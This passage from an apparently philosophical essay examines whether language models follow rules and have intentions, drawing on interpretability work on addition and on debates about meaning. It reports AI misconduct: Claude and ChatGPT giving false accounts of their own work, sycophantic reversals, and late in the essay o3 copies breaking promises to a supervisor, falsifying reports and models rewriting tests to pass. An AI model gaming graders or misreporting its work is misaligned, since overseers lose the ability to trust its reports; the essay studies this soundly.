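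In *ExplorationBench* (2026), AI systems had to discover the rules of invented worlds. Systems that stated more of the rules correctly generally did better on new tasks, with a correlation of 0.85. But systems also failed some tasks for which they had correctly stated every necessary rule.

### Adding around a circle

Researchers can also look inside the network for the method it uses. The classic example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a study of small networks that learned *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 makes 3. The networks learned addition on a "clock" with 113 positions, where 100 + 50 makes 37.

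There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. In a typical version of the experiment, described in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), the network trains on about 3,830 of them, and the experimenters hold back the other 8,939. At first it gets the training sums right and does badly on the rest, as a memorised table would. Much later in training, it fairly suddenly starts getting the rest right too. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

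Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network ends up with. As *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets it out, the network uses a few whole numbers *k*, called frequencies, and for each one it does the following:

1. It represents *a* and *b* as angles of 360° × *ka*/113 and 360° × *kb*/113, by means of their sines and cosines.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of the two angles added together, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This amounts to turning a dial by *a* and then by *b*.
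3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(360° × *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies, which makes the right answer stand out. If *k* = 1, an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1. If *k* = 40, the same wrong answer is 127° away and scores −0.61.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the computation and checking the effect. They also found that the network had been developing the general method before it began to do well on sums held back from training. Memorised answers were still interfering with the method, and performance on the held-back sums jumped once training had removed this memorisation. Before then, a tester who saw only the network's answers would have concluded that it had merely memorised its examples.

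Networks can also learn the same modular addition by different methods, depending on the training setup, according to work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). These networks are like Quine's two Danish schools. Their answers can agree on all 12,769 sums, yet there is a fact about which method each network used, and researchers can discover it without querying the networks.

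Finding the rule depends on using the right mathematics, however. For some years, networks that did modular multiplication seemed to use a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the method looked messy because it had been analysed with a tool suited to addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition by working with exponents, as a slide rule does. On a clock with seven positions, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 6 = 3⁵, which is 5.

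### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models learn to add while learning to predict all kinds of text, so their methods are harder to isolate. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models adding numbers from 0 to 99. The models represented each number by its position along a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For instance, a number's position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives its last digit.

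To test whether the models used these positions, the experimenters gave a model the wrong first number and then replaced its internal state with the circle-and-line pattern for the right number. This moved the output back towards the answer for that number. Destroying the pattern harmed performance about as much as destroying the whole internal state at that point.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36 + 59" when it writes only the result. Two routes operate in parallel:

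1. One route handles the last digits. It registers that the numbers end in 6 and 9, and something like a memorised table for single digits supplies the result: the sum ends in 5.
2. The other route handles rough size. It registers a number near 36 and another near 60, and produces a sum near 92.
3. The model then combines the two results. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

In this account, the model never carries a 1. It uses the rough estimate to find the tens digit instead, and the estimate need not be exact. An estimate of 98 would also have led to 95, but an estimate of 89 would have led to 85. A child who forgot to carry would also write 85, so one could not identify the method from the wrong answer alone. However, a method of this sort would have most trouble when a sum is close to needing or not needing a carry, and the models in Bie and colleagues' experiment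 made many of their mistakes on such sums.

Claude also uses the part that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 in text that isn't about arithmetic. When a citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude uses this part to predict the year, 1995, apparently by adding 36 to a year ending in 9. When the experimenters replaced it with the part that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes similar sharing in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses its ordinary addition mechanism to work out which month comes six months after August. Evans looked for this kind of common cause among sentences. An experimenter who damages the shared mechanism in one task can predict mistakes in the others.

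Lindsey and colleagues' account is limited because they worked with a simplified copy of the model, and their methods gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other models may do something closer to carrying digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that largely separate mechanisms handle each digit position, and that other mechanisms apparently handle carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found traces of the incoming carry in a model's internal states.

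### Stating one method and using another

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers also traced how Claude produced 95 in this longer conversation, and found the same parallel routes.

Quine requires that a rule guiding behaviour be one that the follower can state and that helps to produce the behaviour. Claude can state the rule for carrying but did not use it to reach 95, and it cannot state the parallel method that it did use. Its answer fits both methods, but by Quine's standard neither guided it. Asking for the rule is a good test only if the rule stated is also the one in use. An inspector who visited the Danish schools could identify a boy's grammar by asking him to state a rule, but Claude would answer the same question with a method it had not used.

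The model's account of how it adds differs from its method because it learned the two in different ways. According to Lindsey and colleagues, it learned to explain sums by imitating training text in which people describe carrying. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights, and nothing in that process ensured that the explanation would match the method.

People also misreport their methods. A woman might add 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1, then tell a teacher that she carried the 1, because that is how people explain sums. In the experiments on sorting drawings and objects, resemblance to old examples affected people who had learned the rule, but they would probably have mentioned only the rule if asked how they decided. So Claude's false report does not by itself show that it lacks something people have. However, the woman may be able to recall her shortcut if the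 teacher presses her, but she could not describe the activity of her nerve cells, just as Claude could not describe its parallel routes.

Claude gave this explanation after its answer. If a model writes out the columns first, the written digits become part of its input, and it may really be carrying. Anthropic asks whether such written steps are the ones the model actually uses or whether it is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". In Qwen3-32B, the steps can have no effect on the answer even when they come first. An experimenter could check by changing a written carry from 1 to 0 and letting the model continue. If the answer changes to match, the written steps are helping to produce it.

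### A mechanism without a standard

Internal evidence can show which of two methods produced an answer when both would have given the same one, which Quine doubted anyone could do for native speakers. It is less help in deciding which answers are mistakes. GPT-J, one of the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, got only 80.5 per cent of its sums right, and the same mechanism produced the rest of its answers. We can call it a faulty mechanism for addition, or a faultless one for some other function that differs from addition in nearly 2,000 cases, and a complete map of the network would fit both descriptions.

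The experimenters had good reason to choose the first description. The model's answers are mostly sums, and its internal circles make sense as a way of adding. But the experimenters ran their replacement experiments only on problems the model could answer correctly, and they decided what counted as correct, as Allen and Brooks did. Nothing in the circles shows that GPT-J has its own standard by which some of its answers count as wrong.

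To look for such a standard, an experimenter could swap the same part as in the *Polymer* example while Claude adds 36 and 59. Claude should then give a wrong answer that ends in 8. She could undo the swap and ask it to check. If Claude worked the sum out in columns, withdrew its first answer, and held to 95 when she insisted that the first answer was right, it would be doing much of what people do when they hold themselves to a rule. But it might just have a second mechanism that overrides the first, like the printer that inspects its own pages. Smith's neighbours have the same problem when Smith crosses out her 28, but they already assume that she is trying to get the sum right.

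## Arguments over whether language models have intentions

Smith's neighbours assume that she is trying to get the sum right because she is a person, and people who do sums usually try to get them right. Philosophers disagree about whether we may assume the same of a language model. Much of the dispute is about meaning, because language models mostly produce sentences. People who say something normally have a *communicative intention*, an intention to convey a particular content to an audience. If a sentence could not mean anything without one, every meaningful answer from a chatbot would show that the chatbot had intentions.

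Suppose a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain, and it answers, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, use this example to introduce three claims that cannot all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. A sentence is meaningful only if whoever produces it has a communicative intention.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

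Each claim has opponents. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny that chatbots' sentences mean anything. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think chatbots have intentions. Stone and Stojnić think a sentence can have meaning with no intention behind it.

### "Bat" and "boot"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use an example to argue for the link between meaning and intention. A woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," believing that a flying mammal is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners naturally take her to be talking about that. Most people would still call her statement false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention determines which meaning "bat" has.

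A speaker's intentions also seem to settle what standard of comparison she is using and which variety of English she is speaking. If Sita calls a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall "quite tall", she is right only if she means tall for his age. If she says, "There is something in the boot," the word "boot" means footwear in Canadian English but can also mean part of a car in British English, and her intention determines which variety she is speaking. But she can't mean whatever she likes. In Toronto, she couldn't use "boot" to mean part of a car if she had no reason to expect her listeners to understand.

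Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to every word. Marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could use the same ones, so a speaker must somehow connect her words to the conventions of one language. An ant's trail in the sand might happen to look like Sita's sentence, but the ant has said nothing about bats. They think a chatbot's answer is like the trail. Readers give it an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, which lets them learn from it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot mentions bats, she will learn more by taking "bat" to mean the animal.

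Since few speakers ever think about conventions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an *implicit* intention, which Sita need not be able to put into words. For them, this is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to speak, she intends to talk about the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take their account of implicit knowledge of meaning partly from Evans and Davies, whose imaginary speaker had an internal state for each word.

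This is a weak requirement, since Evans did not even count such states as beliefs. A system might therefore have implicit intentions without having any state that commits it to a course of action.

### Tokens, training and sampling

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models do not meet even this requirement. Before a model receives a text, software cuts it into pieces called tokens and gives each piece a number. The software chooses the pieces for efficiency, so frequent pairs of letters such as "ee" may become tokens even though they mean nothing. The letters "bat" get the same number in a text about caves as in one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that whatever internal state leads a model to write "bat" cannot determine which kind of bat it is writing about.

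They are right about the number but not about the states that develop from it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that a model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, then revises the list layer by layer. At each layer, a mechanism called *attention* adds information from earlier tokens. The state for "bat" will therefore change if the preceding words are about cricket, even though the token's number stays the same. Sita also sees the same three letters whichever bat she is reading about. Stone and Stojnić describe how training pushes the states for some occurrences of "racket" towards whatever helps to predict "tennis" and "serve", and the states for others towards whatever helps to predict "din" and "banging". They cite experiments which indicate that models do distinguish fine-grained senses of words.

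An experimenter could test whether such a state functions as an implicit intention. She could ask a model whether any mammals can fly and, when it writes "bat", replace its internal state with one recorded while it processed a report of a cricket match. If the model then wrote about willow and handles, the state would connect one sense of the word to the model's behaviour. That would be a reason to think that "bat" meant the animal in the original answer, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny. This test would not help if a model began a text with "A bat is stuck in the window", since no earlier words would favour either sense.

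Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that anyone could interpret a model's internal numbers in infinitely many ways. But Kripke's sceptic says the same about everything in Jones's brain, so this objection alone would make Sita's sentences meaningless too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a network trained only on text cannot distinguish whether its numbers stand for words, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. Sita, by contrast, has seen bats, which is a better reason to treat her differently. But many current models also process images, so Goldstein and Levinstein call objections of this type fragile.

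Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that because developers train a model to predict the next token, if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens and not to tell anyone about bats. This assumes that a system aims at whatever its training rewarded. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but Sita is not trying to have descendants when she mentions the bat. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world can help a model predict text. A model that has to continue a physics textbook, for example, will do better if it represents some of the physics internally.

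After this stage, developers usually train a chatbot to produce answers that people rate highly. Stone and Stojnić think this makes communicative intentions harder to ascribe, because people rate the texts and not the facts they convey. A chatbot might learn to begin with "Yes" whenever a user suggests an answer, and then give the correct answer. It would have learned to prefer the word "Yes" regardless of what it was agreeing to. Experiments could settle whether a given chatbot has learned this.

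Hattiangadi and Schoubye's last point is about chance. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then picks one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how much the less likely tokens get picked. For any two tokens,

odds at temperature *T* = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/*T*)

Suppose someone in Jackson Heights asks how to get to New York University. A model gives a probability of 90 per cent to the F train, which is right, and 10 per cent to the 7, which is wrong, so the odds in favour of the F are 9 to 1. At a temperature of 0.7 the odds rise to about 23 to 1, and at a temperature of 2 they fall to 3 to 1, so a quarter of the answers would name the wrong train. Sita also chooses between words when she gives directions, but all of them express the same belief.

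An experimenter can measure how far a model differs from Sita in this respect by asking it the same question 100 times. If it always recommends the F train in slightly different words, chance affects only the wording. If it names the wrong line 25 times, it is hard to say it has a settled view of the route. At a temperature of zero the program always picks the most likely token, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye would hardly say that setting the temperature to zero gives a model intentions. Randomness therefore seems to matter less to their case than they suggest.

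### Meaning without intention

Slips of the tongue suggest that words can mean something the speaker did not intend. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point because what she said is false rather than meaningless. In another example, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

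Sita's intention seemed to determine what she said, while the quiz contestant's did not. Stone and Stojnić can explain both cases, because in their account a speaker's brain selects each word from a mental store by an automatic process that sometimes goes wrong. Sita's brain selected the word for the animal, and the contestant's selected "rats". The word then has the meaning that its history in the language has given it.

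Stone and Stojnić's view is closer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's than their papers' titles suggest. On both accounts, what Sita says about the bat depends on an internal state that leads her to use one word and not another that sounds the same. Only Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this connection an intention. To that extent they disagree about a label, and neither account requires an intention in the stronger sense of a commitment to do something.

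Pronouns are a harder case for Stone and Stojnić. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give this example: "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention can settle whom "she" refers to. Stone and Stojnić reply that rules of language settle what pronouns refer to more often than people realise. They quote a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even when the speaker obviously means Thatcher. So an intention is not always enough to fix what a pronoun refers to. But this doesn't show that a rule always fixes it, and the sentence about the glasses still seems to have two readings.

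Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reach a similar conclusion by thinking about names. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel actually proved it. Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but she has still said something false about him, because she got his name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can get names from its training text in the same way.

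Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Kripke. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark also got the name from other people, but he isn't talking about the emperor, because he doesn't intend to use the name as they do. Stone and Stojnić reply that the aardvark has a new name that merely sounds the same, which is why nobody can say "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" and be talking about both the emperor and the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a speaker may need some very slight intention to belong to a linguistic community, but they see no clear argument that models lack it.

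Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that writes the same sentences as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on its texts would have the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning. On Mandelkern and Linzen's approach, however, two identical models could mean different things because they had learned their words from different people. The philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued that two people could be exactly alike inside and still mean different things by "water" if the liquid in their rivers were different.

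Meaning could also come from the people who build the system. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a derivative kind of reference that depends on design intentions. This account works well for a bank's form letter, whose designers decided what "you" would refer to. Stone and Stojnić object that no designer decides what a chatbot will say, or which words would be right for saying it.

If Stone and Stojnić are right, a chatbot can make a meaningful statement about its own intentions without having any. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it would judge them "by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". It then praised an essay it had not retrieved, and later quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić call its statements false, and a statement must mean something to be false. This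 case, like Claude's account of carrying the 1, shows that asking a system what it is doing is not a reliable way to find out.

### The intentional stance

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin by defending the idea that a model resembles a library or a photocopier, whose output gets its meaning from what people wrote. But models sometimes use names that nobody has used before. In their example, GPT-4 was asked to rename a historical figure and wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, helped to run the Terror and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited this reference from earlier texts. The reference would be easy to explain if GPT-4 had intended to refer to him.

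Stone and Stojnić doubt that the explanation is needed. They think that if a friend muddled her history and wrote the same description with another revolutionary, Paul Barras, in mind, the text would still be about Robespierre, because the facts in it fit him. Some readers may feel that it is about nobody in particular, or that it is a mistaken description of Barras.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can easily accept that GPT-4 had the intention. *Interpretationism* is the view that to have beliefs and intentions is to behave in ways that are well explained and predicted by ascribing them. Its best-known defender, Daniel Dennett, distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. We can work it out from the machine's physics, we can assume that the program works as designed and follow its instructions, or we can adopt the *intentional stance* and treat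 the computer as a rational agent. To take this stance, we assume that the computer wants to win, work out what it should believe about the position, and expect it to make the move that best serves its goal. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires.

The intentional stance is only worth adopting if it does better than the alternatives. We could say that the control box of a traffic light wants to give each road its turn, but we would learn nothing from this that we couldn't learn from the stored sequence. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and intentions, and does not require consciousness or intelligence. Jennings's amoeba might qualify. So an interpretationist who says that ChatGPT has intentions may be claiming less than her listeners suppose.

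Goldstein and Levinstein ask how well language models meet the interpretationist's standard. They think the best evidence comes from *agents*, models that use tools such as code editors and web browsers to carry out long tasks. A coding agent breaks a task into parts, writes and tests the code, and tries something else when a test fails. It often writes out a plan and then follows it. Following a plan in this way is the kind of commitment that Bratman thought distinguishes an intention from a desire, and that Stone and Stojnić doubted chatbots could make.

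Goldstein and Levinstein also caution that an agent gets its goals from its user's instructions. This seems a weak objection to ascribing intentions, since Anscombe's man at the pump got his task from whoever paid him and still intended to pump. They add that agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. That would limit how long an intention could last, but someone with severe amnesia can still intend to finish her cup of tea.

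They think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have intentions. A slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see it as pursuing one goal by various means. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent. An agent that wants to beat you at chess today need have nothing in common with yesterday's agent that wanted to write a poem. On this view, each agent's intentions last for only one conversation, which leaves an observer with less behaviour from which to identify them. Another reply is that the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to achieve it. But almost any answer could please some user, so this hypothesis explains very little unless it predicts which answers the model will *not* give. Testing such predictions requires experiments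 on what models are trying to do.

### Going whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue more directly that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They begin with simple observations, such as that it answers questions and makes suggestions, and argue that these abilities belong to a network of connected abilities and mental states. Roughly, a system that answers a question must understand it, and a system that understands questions and tries to answer them must have beliefs and goals. They deny that their argument depends on functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or an intention because of the role it plays.

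Cappelen and Dever devote much of their case to answering sceptics. Sceptics often say that a language model is "just autocomplete" because it only predicts the next word. Cappelen and Dever reply that a van Gogh painting is plant pigment suspended in oil, but nobody concludes that it is just that. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, similarly notes that neural mechanisms of some sort produce our own utterances, and asks whether models, like people, converse for reasons. Cappelen and Dever also deny that poor performance shows that a model has no mind. They point out that children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but we do not doubt that they have thoughts and plans.

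These replies defeat some bad arguments against intentions in machines but give little reason to believe that machines have intentions. The positive case depends on the opening observations, which critics will not accept as they stand. "It answered my question" could mean only that the user typed a question and got the information she wanted, which is also true of a search engine. If it means that the system understood her and tried to help, it already assumes much of what Cappelen and Dever want to prove. Guinzburg's conversation shows how such observations can mislead, since a user could easily have reported that ChatGPT was reading her essays.

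Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be if ChatGPT had one. An interpretationist can at least say that such an intention would be whatever best explains ChatGPT's behaviour.

### A lookup table and a puppet

The standard objection to interpretationism is that two systems could behave identically although only one of them has a mind. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It could talk like a person for an hour just by looking up replies. Christopher Peacocke imagined a human-looking body that a computer on Mars controls by radio.

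Interpretationists can reply that nobody could build the table. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So we could be sure that something that conversed well for an hour was not using such a table. This supports using behaviour as evidence of intentions. It is a weaker defence of the claim that having intentions *consists in* behaving in a certain way, because a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to a definition.

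A different reply is that the intentions exist but belong to something other than the system being observed. Whoever filled in Block's table must have chosen sensible answers, and the table's output reflects those choices. If a person were working the puppet, its movements would reflect that person's intentions. On this view the behaviour is evidence of a mind, but an observer who sees only the behaviour may attribute that mind to the wrong thing. Someone messaging a chatbot could make this mistake if an employee were secretly typing the replies.

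Interpretationists can also accept that the table has intentions, which few people find believable, or require that a system produce its behaviour in a certain way. Adding this requirement answers the objection, but interpretationists who do so give up the idea that behaviour is all that matters.

A language model is far too small to contain Block's table, but it might still rely on many memorised answers and shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein argue against this by citing the networks that learned a general method for modular addition, and a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers gave the Othello network only lists of moves, then trained a separate program to read from its internal states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The program was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. In another test, the researchers left out of the training data every game that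 began with a particular one of the four possible first moves. The network played equally well in games that began with that move.

So the network was not just repeating games. Other researchers have suggested, however, that it computes its next move from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. It usually produced legal moves, but that is no evidence that it was trying to win, because a system can represent the board without intending anything.

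Philosophers also disagree about how much a model's internal states can show about its intentions. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods for finding beliefs, desires or intentions in these states are too fragile, and that researchers should base their interpretations on behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein expect internal evidence to settle more, at least for those who think that a belief is an internal state with the right causal role. Both kinds of evidence are needed here, because behaviour alone would not expose the puppet, and a researcher who found a state labelled "win" would still have to show that it made the network play to win.

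### Whether training counts as correction

Other philosophers approach the question through norms. If using a word means following a rule for it, as Sellars and Brandom thought, a speaker must belong to a practice in which people hold one another to such rules. Chatbots take part in this practice in an odd way. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge held the lawyers responsible for breaking a rule, but nobody thought of holding ChatGPT responsible for producing the false sentences.

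Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, ask whether chatbots can follow rules, and they distinguish three cases. A system follows a rule *explicitly* if it knows the rule and applies it, and *implicitly* if it really follows the rule without knowing that it does. Its rule-following is only *apparent* if its behaviour merely fits the rule. They think chatbots do not follow the rules of language explicitly, and that people seldom do either. The difficult question is whether chatbots follow them implicitly.

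Janović and Babič use the work of the philosopher Paul Horwich, who held that a word gets its meaning from a law describing the circumstances in which speakers accept sentences that contain it. The law is an idealisation, like the gas laws in physics, so occasional mistakes do not refute it. Someone implicitly follows the rule for a word if such a law governs her use of it. Chatbots do well by this standard, since their use of most words matches the community's very closely. Horwich also considered requiring that a speaker sometimes correct herself against her first inclination, though he was not sure this was necessary. Janović and Babič think chatbots largely fail to meet this condition, because a chatbot revises an answer only when a user prompts it to.

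This was a fair description of early chatbots but is out of date for agents that test their own code and rewrite it when a test fails. A defender of Janović and Babič could say that the tests provide the standard and the agent only responds to them, like the printer that inspects its pages. This argument is more convincing when a programmer wrote the tests than when the agent did.

Janović and Babič also consider whether a model might already have done its correcting during training. In training by feedback, people choose the better answer from each pair. A second network learns to predict their choices, and a training program then adjusts the model's weights so that its answers score higher. This resembles Sellars's account of how parents teach a child to say "red".

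But Janović and Babič point out that a child who adopts a norm also learns to react when someone breaks it, whereas a model acquires only an imperfect "immunity" to breaking it. In Sellars's terms, training by feedback could explain how a model comes to conform to a pattern, but not how it could come to criticise departures from it. Models may sometimes do this, since a chatbot will point out grammatical mistakes in a user's essay. However, the user usually has to ask first, while a spelling checker marks mistakes without being asked.

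Stone and Stojnić cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that chatbots often abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training can teach a model to give way. A person who holds herself to a rule accepts some corrections and rejects others, like the speaker from Norwich who defended "she walk". If a model switches from 95 to 85 as readily as from 85 to 95, its corrections are evidence that it defers to the user, not that it is trying to add.

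## Tests of what an AI system is trying to do

A model that abandons a correct answer whenever a user objects may be trying to please the user. Training can also teach a model to seek high scores. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called a *grader* scores a model's attempts at many tasks, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. On a coding task, the grader may run the model's code against a set of tests. A model that writes good code after this training may be aiming to give users what they want, or at whatever the grader rewards.

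Both hypotheses fit the record, because the grader usually rewards what users want. They predict different behaviour only where the two aims conflict:

| Case | The user wants | The grader rewards | A model that aims to help writes | A model that aims at the score writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | correct code | correct code | correct code | correct code |
| Faulty test | correct code | code that repeats the test's mistake | correct code | code that repeats the mistake |
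| Matter of style | single quotes | double quotes | single quotes | double quotes |
| No grader | correct code | nothing | correct code | hard to predict |

A thousand ordinary tasks would not change the odds between these hypotheses, just as Jones's small sums did not change the odds between plus and quus. Setting up a task where the two aims conflict is not enough either, because a model that has not noticed the faulty test will write correct code whichever aim it has. The tester also has to know, or control, what the model believes about the user and the grader.

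### Giving a model opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to control these beliefs. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because they expected a model to disbelieve odd claims, such as that OpenAI's leaders insist on a certain kind of loop, and perhaps to recognise the test. In one trial, a model chose to side with users, which fits the aim of helping, but the reason it gave was that graders would reward that choice.

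They therefore trained models on invented documents, such as style guides, training manuals and meeting transcripts. Each set of about 4,600 documents treats one preference as established fact. The documents describe what the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders prefer. They never describe how a model behaves, because a model might copy behaviour it had read about.

Changing one belief at a time did not show what a model was trying to do. A model that starts using double quotes after learning that the grader rewards them may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a certain way of building lists. It concluded that the leaders must support the law, and built its lists that way.

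The solution was to train two copies of each model on opposite stories. One copy learns that the grader rewards double quotes and that users prefer single quotes, and the other learns the reverse. The researchers then compare how often the copies use double quotes:

gap = rate when the grader wants them and users do not − rate when users want them and the grader does not

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, a model that follows users has a negative one, and a model that follows neither has a gap near zero. If a model tends to use double quotes anyway, that tendency raises both rates and largely cancels out. To average over habits with different starting rates, the researchers convert each rate *r* to log-odds, ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)). On this scale, a rise from 90 to 99 per cent is much larger than a rise from 50 to 59.

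Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the gaps identified the right target every time. On three other sets of tasks, however, the results for the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version rather than to the method, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the new training had not worked very well. They may be right, but their explanation makes a small gap in favour of the grader hard to interpret when nobody knows a model's aims in advance.

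### What changed during o3's training

The researchers then tested four copies of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to favour the grader grew as training went on, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. Its tendency to favour one of those three over another changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

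Højmark and colleagues directly examined whether the rise occurred because the later copies remembered the documents better. They also examined several other explanations, and found none that could account for the rise. The small gaps between the other authorities do not rule out better memory, because a model that has no preference between obeying users and obeying European law will show no gap however well it remembers what each requires.

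They tested honesty as well as style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and must then choose between keeping its promise and finishing the job. The table shows how often each copy of o3 broke its promise:

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the job finished |
|---|---|---|
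| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any documents, the late copy already broke its promise about as often as in the 87 per cent condition. So its behaviour changed little when it learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but a great deal when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that the model had already been acting as if finishing was what counted. The pattern was similar in another task, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

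Another research organisation, Redwood Research, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by rewriting the tests. In one of them, a version of gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on short tasks was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, a version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. None of the invented documents mentioned rewriting tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than this one way of cheating.

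All the evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The method also compares only the authorities that the researchers name, and something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence o3 more than any of them. The researchers needed many attempts to write documents that worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that it does not care about the grader, or only that it has not absorbed the documents. The test also cannot show why a model wants a high score, because a model that valued the score for its own sake and a model that wanted it as a way to avoid retraining would both follow the grader.

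### What a system would do if its actions had other effects

Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about the results of its actions and see whether it acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

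Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability *p* = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

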